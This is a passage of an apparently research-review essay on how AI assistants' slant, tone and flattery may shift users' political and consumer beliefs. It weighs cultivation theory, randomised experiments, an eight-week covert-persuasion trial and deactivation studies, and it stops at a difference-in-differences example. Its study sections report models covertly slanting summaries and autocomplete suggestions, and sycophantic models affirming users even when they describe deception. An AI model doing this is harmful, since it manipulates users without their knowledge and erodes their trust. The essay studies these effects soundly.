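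The second and third rows can come about in two ways. The first few exposures may produce most of the effect. Or light viewers may pick up television's picture of the world from friends, newspapers and politicians who got it from television, which is the spillover described earlier. A larger sample would not help in either case, because it would only measure a differential of two, or zero, more precisely.

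Saturation explains why a small differential can't rule out a large effect, but it isn't evidence of one, because the differential would also be zero if television had no influence. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a time or place without television. People who choose not to watch are a poor substitute because they are few and differ from most people in other ways, which may be why Hirsch's non-viewers were so fearful.

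About half of US adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots, so researchers can still compare users with non-users. The comparison is imperfect because many non-users must read AI search summaries, or emails, articles and posts that other people wrote with an assistant. A survey that records people's beliefs and how much they use assistants now will provide a baseline that no survey begun after near-universal adoption could.

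### What carries over to assistants

The closest parallel is repetition from one source. A regular user might read thousands of answers a year from the same model, with the same habits of hedging and emphasis. An assistant may therefore fit cultivation theory better than television did. The media scholar Horace Newcomb, whom McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* quotes, objected in 1978 that television's messages were far less uniform than the theory assumed. Thousands of people wrote for television, whereas one model writes all the answers its users receive. Researchers can measure the model's tilt, which is an easier version of Gerbner's first step. But even the earliest users of ChatGPT have had it for only about four years, while many of Gerbner's respondents had watched television for two decades or more.

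The biggest difference between assistants and television is that assistant users choose the subject. Gerbner assumed that most people watched television unselectively, so total hours were a fair measure of exposure to its recurring messages. The 2021 meta-analysis gives this some support, since overall viewing had a stronger link with beliefs than viewing of particular genres, although that link weakened over time. Total hours with an assistant would be a much worse measure. A programmer who spends three hours a day with an assistant on code may never see an answer about immigration, while someone who uses it for ten minutes a day may ask about little else.

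Social media may be a better guide here. Hermann and colleagues found larger correlations when studies measured exposure to specific types of content rather than general use, and smaller ones when studies measured active use. Cultivation might therefore be weaker among assistant users, who have to ask for what they read, but questioning an assistant is different from posting on social media. It is also unclear how much greater choice changes cultivation even for television. Prince (2018) surveyed 509 adults about streaming, recording and watching on phones and laptops for *Conceptualizing television viewing in the digital age*, and found only mixed evidence that newer ways of viewing altered cultivation.

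Answers also vary between users. If an assistant tends to agree with whoever is asking, views on the left and right might move further apart. If it gives everyone the same moderate answer, they might move closer together, as mainstreaming predicts. The national average could stay the same in both cases, so a cultivation study of assistants has to measure the spread of opinion as well as the average, and specify in advance which groups it will compare.

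Changes between versions of an assistant can also hide its effect. An assistant might lean towards one side of an issue for six months and equally far towards the other for the next six. People's beliefs might shift with it both times, but a survey at the end of the year could find no link between their beliefs and their total use. Researchers would need to know which version each person used and when. But an abrupt change lets them compare beliefs before and after it, which was rarely possible with television because its programmes stayed similar over time.

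No cultivation study of assistant users appears to have been published yet, although recent preprints may include one. The nearest work concerns perceived influence. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,004 Americans how much they thought ChatGPT influenced them and other people, and related the gap between the two answers to support for regulation. People may misjudge how much ChatGPT influences them and others, particularly if the influence comes from wording they never noticed.

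A study modeled on Gerbner's could start with existing tools: a measured tilt in assistants' tone, survey questions with an "assistant answer" that matches the tilt, and a measure of how much each person uses assistants on the subject. If the true correlation between assistant use and the belief were only 0.02, even a sample large enough to detect it would not show that use caused the belief, because an unmeasured trait with a correlation of just 0.14 with both could produce the whole result.

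## Short experiments on slanted wording and flattering tone

Random assignment removes the problem of unmeasured traits. If chance decides who reads a slanted answer and who reads a more neutral one, the two groups will on average be alike in education, politics and everything else. A difference in their later opinions that is too large to be explained by chance must come from what they read. Researchers have run many such experiments with AI, nearly all in a single sitting. In most, they told the AI to take a side, so there is much less evidence about the ordinary answers an AI gives when nobody has told it to persuade.

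### Four accounts of two historical events

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested ordinary AI answers on 1,912 Americans. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

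Participants read one of four kinds of summary, chosen at random: one from Wikipedia, a default one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and gave it no political aim. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

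| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved the average by 0.10 points, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step on the scale. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the change, because both averages lie about halfway between 3 (moderate) and 4 (somewhat liberal).

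This experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.14 SD. Comparing two groups takes 2 × 7.84 / d² people in each, where d is the effect in SD, so an effect of 0.14 SD requires 800 per group. An even split would have put about 478 in each. An experiment of that size usually detects effects of 0.18 SD or more, but has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting one of 0.14 SD. When the chance of detection is that low, estimates that reach significance tend to be too high.

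The results for separate groups of readers are a further reason for caution. When liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately, the default summaries had no significant effect compared with Wikipedia in any group. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. These results are hard to reconcile with the average effect across all readers, which requires that at least some of them were affected.

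Sample size may explain part of the conflict. If the three ideological groups were equally large, each comparison had about 160 readers per version and would usually have detected only effects of 0.31 SD or more. Alternatively, slightly more liberals may have received the default version by chance, which would create an overall difference that disappears within each group. The deliberately liberal summaries did move all three groups, by about 0.2 points each, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives.

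The experiment also covered only two events, both involving left-wing protest, so it can't show how default summaries of other subjects affect readers. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots. This suggests the model has a tilt, but nobody measured its effect on readers. Wikipedia, the experiment's benchmark, is not a neutral standard. Two accurate summaries can also select different facts, so the experiment doesn't fully separate tone from content.

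### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Writing assistants could also influence people by offering words that users then adopt as their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favor or oppose social media.

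In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few users noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed.

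Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more contested subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of tests, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

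People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Another group read the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. The list had a weaker effect, so writing with the AI apparently influences people beyond the effect of its arguments.

About 30% of the assisted writers accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. These writers selected themselves, so comparing them with unaided writers is not a randomised test. But the selection probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted none should contain more of these people than average.

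In the second experiment, 1,097 people reported their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved towards its side, while the comparison group didn't move. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

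Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. If the researchers divided people evenly among four groups (unaided, assisted, warned and told afterwards), each had about 274 members, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.24 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for participants' earlier opinions. The study could therefore have missed the benefit of a warning that removed a small part of the effect.

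Warnings worked better in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions after some of them had seen a message saying that it leaned towards the opposing party. A strong version of the message reduced the chatbot's influence by 28% and a light version by 23%, so most of its influence remained. People may have more reason to resist a political opponent than a tool with an unspecified bias.

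The autocomplete experiments are weaker evidence about tone than they might seem, because the suggestions contained arguments. Science News gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" and was shown a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The slant was also extreme. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned side. By the earlier formula for tilts, an auditor using a 50% benchmark would usually need fewer than 20 suggestions to detect this slant, even though users can evidently miss it.

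### What the slanted version is compared with

An AI's estimated influence depends on what the comparison group does instead. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans chatted freely with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told participants about the slant, and four in five began by asking what the topic was. In one task, participants divided a city's spare budget among four services. Democrats who had consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Recognising the bias did not reduce its influence, which fits the failure of the autocomplete warnings.

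On two obscure topics that liberals usually support, however, the liberal model moved opinion no further than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. A researcher who only compared the two models would have concluded that the liberal one had no influence.

A web search is often a more realistic comparison, since many people would use one if they had no assistant. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,147 UK residents, in which people researched two of four political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Researching an issue made participants agree more with progressive statements about it, by 0.23 on the study's scale. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a margin of about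 0.14 either way. The chatbots influenced their users, but had little or no detectable effect beyond that of search engines.

### Varying tone and information separately

An experiment can isolate tone by changing it while holding the amount of information constant. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinion statements before and after reading an AI response. The researchers independently varied how many facts, statistics and sources the response contained and how confident it sounded. Less confident responses used words such as "might" and "possibly", while more confident ones used words such as "clearly" and "proven".

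Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how sure people were of their views, but were less likely to make them switch sides. An auditor could therefore be wrong to assume that the most assertive assistant is the most influential. Responses that sounded unsure sometimes moved people away from the AI's position, often because people had misread it. Every participant read AI responses, so the experiment compares tones with one another and doesn't measure the total influence of any of them.

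*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) applied the same logic to flattery. Participants looked up ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The information they received was either for or against it, and the tone was either neutral or highly flattering, which made four conditions. Researchers can measure the effect of slant by comparing the two conditions that supported ranked-choice voting with the two that opposed it, and the effect of flattery by comparing the two flattering conditions with the two neutral ones.

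Slanted information strongly affected opinions of ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that an assistant's manner can change opinions by itself. Nobody received balanced information, so the measured effect of slant is the difference in opinion between people given opposite slants. If both slants were equally powerful, each moved people about half that far from where a balanced answer would have left them. People who had already encountered ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to slant and flattery, which suggests that assistants can influence opinions most on obscure subjects.

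The evidence about who else is susceptible is inconsistent. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who trusted AI were less influenced by slanted information. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found nearly the opposite. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues, some with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms, and several of the summaries' effects were stronger among people with more trust in AI. Compared with a page that had no summary, summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 SD in the direction of their emphasis. Support for related policies didn't always change as well. It moved by 0.23 SD after a summary of harms but by only 0.04 SD, indistinguishable from zero, after a summary of benefits.

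### Flattery may leave the average unchanged

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, including when users described manipulation or deception. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that flattery poses a different danger from false statements, because an overly agreeable assistant selects responses that reinforce what each user already believes. Opposite shifts among supporters and opponents could then cancel out in the average, as in the earlier example of personalised election answers, so researchers have to measure how much each person's beliefs change.

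In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed beliefs more than the default did. The estimated extra effect was 0.03, with a range from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.26 for researching a topic at all. This null result is fairly precise, but it concerns the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones. An assistant that strengthened some people's accurate beliefs and other people's errors could leave that gap unchanged. The study's measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would also have missed people whose existing views hardened. The trial is good evidence that the instructions did not make people less informed on average, but weaker evidence that flattery had no effect.

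### Rare slants and common ones

The largest effect in this group of studies comes from a study of shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases. They then had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the original reviews.

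For this test, the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the study, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. The most common change, in 6.2% to 21.2% of summaries, was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

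If 2% of summaries raised willingness to buy by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be 0.64 points. The more common shift from positive to neutral could cancel or reverse this. The experiment shows how much a large change in framing can matter, but an estimate of framing's effect on shoppers in general would have to weight each kind of change by how often it occurs.

### Open persuasion as a yardstick

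AI has much larger effects when it openly argues a case. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), elite debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On a 100-point scale, the default history summaries moved opinion by 2.5 points, about a fifth as much as AI did in the debating experiment. Biased autocomplete moved it by nearly 12, close to the effect of open argument. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different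 issues and questions.

### Why one exposure cannot be multiplied

All these experiments measured opinions soon after exposure. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift from biased autocomplete lasts for weeks or whether repeated use would enlarge it. The researchers also chose the topics. Outside an experiment, many people would never ask about the Seattle strike, and those who did might already have firm views about unions. Users can also choose a different assistant, which might limit how much flattery they receive, because participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did not prefer more flattering AI.

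These experiments also mostly leave out competing sources. Xu and colleagues came closest to including them, by placing the AI summary among ordinary search results. The summary still moved opinion, but a summary of harms affected attitudes less when it appeared in the middle of the page than at the top. In daily life, people also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians between AI answers.

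Nobody can calculate the total effect of repeated exposure by multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures, but small effects may still add up. Daniel Karell, senior author of the history experiment, said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the experiment's effects were modest "but could compound" for frequent users. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* similarly argues that a small bias can matter when AI systems repeat it in billions of daily interactions.

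In the history experiment, two summaries moved the average from 3.47 to 3.57 on a five-point scale. If every further pair added another 0.10, the average would pass the top of the scale with the sixteenth pair. The added effect must therefore shrink at some point, but a one-session experiment can't show when.

Forgetting alone makes an enormous difference. Suppose each exposure moves opinion by s, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure. After n exposures, the total shift is s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or simply n × s if nothing fades. With s = 0.10:

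| Share of the shift that survives to the next exposure | Shift after 10 exposures | Shift after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Simple multiplication corresponds to the last row, where 100 exposures produce a shift of ten points on a scale only four points wide. The experiment estimates s but provides no information about r.

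Even the figures in the other rows hold only if every answer concerns the same opinion, leans the same way and has as much effect as the first. A familiar argument may lose its effect, an answer about strikes may not change views on nuclear power, and a new version of the assistant may lean the other way. Multiplication could also underestimate the total, because later answers might have more influence if users came to trust the assistant, and spillover would reach people who never used it. Measuring the net effect requires experiments that follow people over time, such as an eight-week experiment from 2026.

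An average effect scales up with the number of people, provided they all get the same exposure and respond as the participants did. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the experiments measured attitudes rather than votes, and everyone in the assisted groups received slanted suggestions on the issue in question.

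Most people in a population may have no such exposure. If 5% of adults read summaries like GPT-4o's default ones and nobody else changed their mind, an effect of 0.14 SD among readers would be 0.007 SD across the population. Researchers would need about 320,000 people in each of two surveys to detect a change that small.

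## Experiments that follow assistant users for weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's minds over eight weeks of use. They preregistered the study and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

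The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Its effect was about ten times as large in SD but about twenty times as large in percentage points, partly because rounding greatly affects a figure as small as 1. The 21 points are close to the 20 that Chen and colleagues found for one conversation about immigration. The participants were therefore about as persuadable as those in ordinary survey experiments, so unusual stubbornness can't explain why the covert arguments had so little effect.

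The study could not measure an effect as small as 0.034 SD precisely. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups would usually detect only effects of 0.12 SD or more. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower that threshold to about 0.07 SD if earlier and later opinions had a correlation of 0.8. The margin of error would still be about 0.05 SD either way, so the true covert effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Even so, the experiment gives strong evidence that eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions much less than one open conversation did.

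A shift of 1 percentage point is twice as large as the earlier example of a diffuse belief shift, which was one user in 200, though it looks negligible beside a shift of 21 points.

### How often a subject arises and how much each exchange persuades

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied this division to chatbots. If the effects don't fade, the average shift in a group is roughly k × s, where k is the average number of conversations that touch on the subject and s is how far each one moves the user. In a survey experiment, k is one because everyone has to discuss the chosen subject. In the eight-week experiment, k depended on what participants happened to talk about.

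An average shift of 0.034 SD fits very different combinations of the two:

| Relevant conversations per participant in eight weeks | Shift per conversation (SD) | Strength relative to the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one participant in ten has one) | 0.34 | Nearly equal |
| 1 | 0.034 | About a tenth |
| 8 (one a week) | 0.004 | About 1/85 |

In the first row, covert argument works almost as well as open argument but is rare. That would be worrying for an assistant with a habitual tone, because a tone present in every answer has many more chances to influence people. In the last row, the subject comes up every week but the arguments have almost no effect, which would be fairly reassuring.

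Researchers who run their own chatbot can count the relevant conversations in its logs. They can then take everyone who raised the policy at least once and compare those in the covert group with those in the unmodified group. The covert chatbot behaved normally until the subject came up, so it couldn't have influenced whether someone raised it for the first time. Exposure to the covert arguments is therefore still random among these people, and the difference between the two groups estimates the effect on those who were exposed. Comparing participants who raised the policy with those who didn't would be misleading, since people who ask about a tax or a tariff differ from people who never do.

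An exchange can probably shift opinions even when its slant is hidden, since the biased autocomplete described earlier did so although few users noticed the slant. But everyone in those experiments had to write about the chosen subject, and the suggestions were full of arguments.

The amount of argument probably matters a lot to how persuasive an AI is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that coached human experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. This suggests that the AI's usual advantage comes from supplying more information. A chatbot that includes an argument in an answer about something else has room for much less information.

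Evidence conflicts on what a single conversation does when nobody has told the AI to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models that argued a side persuaded people, while models that only gave information had no detectable effect. The estimate for the informational models was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

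*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a different result for voice assistants. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). An assistant told to push neither way moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", compared with a control group. An assistant that argued for "too far" moved them 0.38 points that way, so the neutral instructions had about as much effect as one of the persuasive ones. The control group did not talk to an AI, so some of the shift could come from discussing the subject rather than from the assistant's manner.

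Timing also accounts for part of the tenfold gap. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a covert argument from the second week. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. At that rate, a shift of 0.36 SD would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.15 SD, about four times the covert effect instead of ten.

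### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a convincing argument against the common extrapolation of multiplying a 20-point effect by the number of chatbot users, which assumes that all of them will debate the policy. The survey experiments hold up well, since the third group reproduced their result.

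The conclusion offers much less reassurance about tone. Both the covert group and its comparison group used a chatbot with some habitual way of hedging, emphasising and agreeing. Suppose this manner made everyone three points more favourable to the policy over the eight weeks, and the covert arguments then moved opinion by one point. The difference between the groups would still be one point. The experiment measures what covert argument adds to a normal assistant's influence, which cancels out in the comparison. To measure the influence of tone, researchers would have to vary it in all answers, for instance by giving one group a version that hedges more or agrees less.

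The experiment also covered only one policy, whereas a tilt could affect opinions on many topics. Suppose an assistant moved 20 attitudes by 0.034 SD each in the same political direction, and each pair of attitudes had a correlation of 0.2. A person's average across all 20 would then move by 0.034 × √(20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)), or 0.07 of that average's SD. In SD terms, this is about twice the shift in each attitude, because much of the variation in individual answers averages out. A study that asks about many topics can therefore detect a broad tilt more easily than a study that asks about one, provided the researchers first use an audit to predict the direction of each shift.

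Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use. If 40% of each month's shift lasted into the next, as with the open conversations, a shift of 0.034 SD after two months would level off at about 0.04 SD. If nothing faded, it would reach 0.2 SD within a year. Neither figure is a forecast, because habits of wording may fade faster or slower than explicit arguments. A second survey some months after the chatbot returned to normal would narrow the range considerably.

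The design also could not capture spillover to relatives and colleagues outside the study. Measuring it would require surveying participants' friends, or assigning whole towns or workplaces to different versions of a chatbot.

Long experiments should also measure people's confidence and behaviour, because changes in either may not show up in average attitudes. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that any conversation increased it. Someone can become less sure about a policy and still choose the same side. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on what people did, but effects on attitudes did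 not predict them.

### Winning attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI's political influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones. Cost estimates give this some support. By Simon's account, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This is a much smaller saving than one might expect, given that AI can produce arguments at almost no cost.

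Experience in the 2026 US midterm elections also fits Simon's argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026; roughly, "AI persuades by flooding you, not by understanding you") similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise judges that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory, but adds that persuasive ability is unusually hard to measure.

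Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, so if it was persuasive, they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, which is evidence against a large effect from the advertisements. But polls can miss by four points for other reasons, so this comparison could not detect a one-point shift in either direction. Tadepalli limits the argument to messages that directly communicate information and opinions, and nearly all the evidence concerns campaigns and influence operations that had to interrupt people to reach them.

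The best reply to Simon is that an assistant's users arrive with a question and read the answer because they want it, so the assistant doesn't have to interrupt anyone. A person who would never agree to debate trade policy with a chatbot may still ask why a washing machine has become so expensive, and the answer has to describe tariffs somehow. The Huxiu essay adds that if AI becomes the main gateway to search, shopping and political information, small effects could add up to a great deal of power. It also warns that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

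Some evidence suggests that people also lower their guard with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion with a partner who took the opposite side. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with something that couldn't be persuaded. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and few people have a settled view on that, so the result provides little evidence about Simon's second bottleneck.

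The reply shows that Simon's first bottleneck restricts campaigns much more than it restricts an assistant's everyday tone, but not that the tone has much effect. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot already had its users' attention and still changed their views very little on the one policy it argued about. Those who worry about tone need evidence that frequent, mild wording changes views more than occasional covert argument does, and no experiment described so far provides it.

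### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can also remove an assistant, rather than modify it, and see what changes. The comparison then measures the effect of the whole assistant, including its ordinary tone, which cancelled out in the eight-week experiment.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for 14 days and the rest, as a comparison group, for one day. Asking both groups to abstain makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expect, and was meant to keep people from dropping out. A browser extension blocked the websites of more than 30 assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device.

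Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the comparison group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

These estimates are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made the comparison more precise than that, but the evidence for the loneliness result was still only moderate (p = 0.03), and such results tend to overestimate the effect. Dropout also differed between the groups. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group, who stood to earn much less for abstaining. Statistical adjustments for this gave similar results,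 but they can't correct for unmeasured reasons for leaving. Of those who finished the 14-day condition, 81% had complied fully.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) asked people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Both results could be right, since a conversation with a companion may comfort someone at the time, while an assistant that answers everyday questions may replace a call to a friend. Introducing an AI to new users is also a different intervention from withdrawing one from established users, and the two could have different effects on political beliefs too.

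Zhao and colleagues did not ask about beliefs, but their design could easily include such questions. Researchers would first audit ChatGPT to find subjects on which its answers lean one way. Before and after the 14 days, they would ask participants about those subjects and about others on which the audit found no lean. If the assistant had been moving people's opinions, those who gave it up should drift away from its position on the subjects where it leans, but show no such drift on the others.

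Social-media researchers have already asked such questions. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Leaving reduced users' knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations and the polarisation of their political views by 0.16 standard deviations. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Leaving either platform for six weeks had almost no effect on polarisation, and the estimates were precise. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but this result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

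The effect of leaving also depends on what people do instead. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed did, particularly if they lived among people of their own ethnicity. Someone who gives up ChatGPT may turn to a search engine with its own AI summaries, or to friends who share their politics.

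Abstention also can't remove an influence that has already sunk in. Suppose that years of use have shifted a group's opinion by 0.10 SD, and that the shift begins to fade as soon as people stop using the assistant. The time it takes to fade by half determines how much of it a 14-day experiment could find:

| Time for half the shift to fade | Change after 14 days (SD) | People needed in each group |
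|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.075 | 2,800 |
| One month | 0.028 | 20,500 |
| One year | 0.003 | 2.3 million |

Adjusting for earlier opinions would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make the last row feasible. The longer a shift lasts, the less of it disappears during the experiment, so a null result would mean only that opinions had not moved back within two weeks. A longer abstention would help, but fewer people would agree to it. Zhao and colleagues already had to exclude anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may well rely on it most.

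## Natural experiments from media roll-outs to changes in public language

The experiments on assistants described so far lasted weeks at most and included only people who agreed to take part. A natural experiment can cover years and whole populations because it replaces random assignment with an accident that exposed some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

A staggered roll-out can provide a natural experiment. If a product reaches some towns years before others, the later towns can serve as the comparison group. A launch, ban or outage changes exposure suddenly, so researchers can compare people just before and just after it. In both cases, the timing has to be unrelated to how opinion was already changing. If a conservative channel launched first in towns that were already drifting to the right, the channel would appear to have caused the shift.

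### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a phone company starts installing an assistant on every phone it sells in one region but not in another. The invented figures below show the share of people in each region who support some policy.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the assistant | 48% | 53% | +5 |
| Region without it | 44% | 48% | +4 |
| Difference between regions | 4 | 5 | **+1** |

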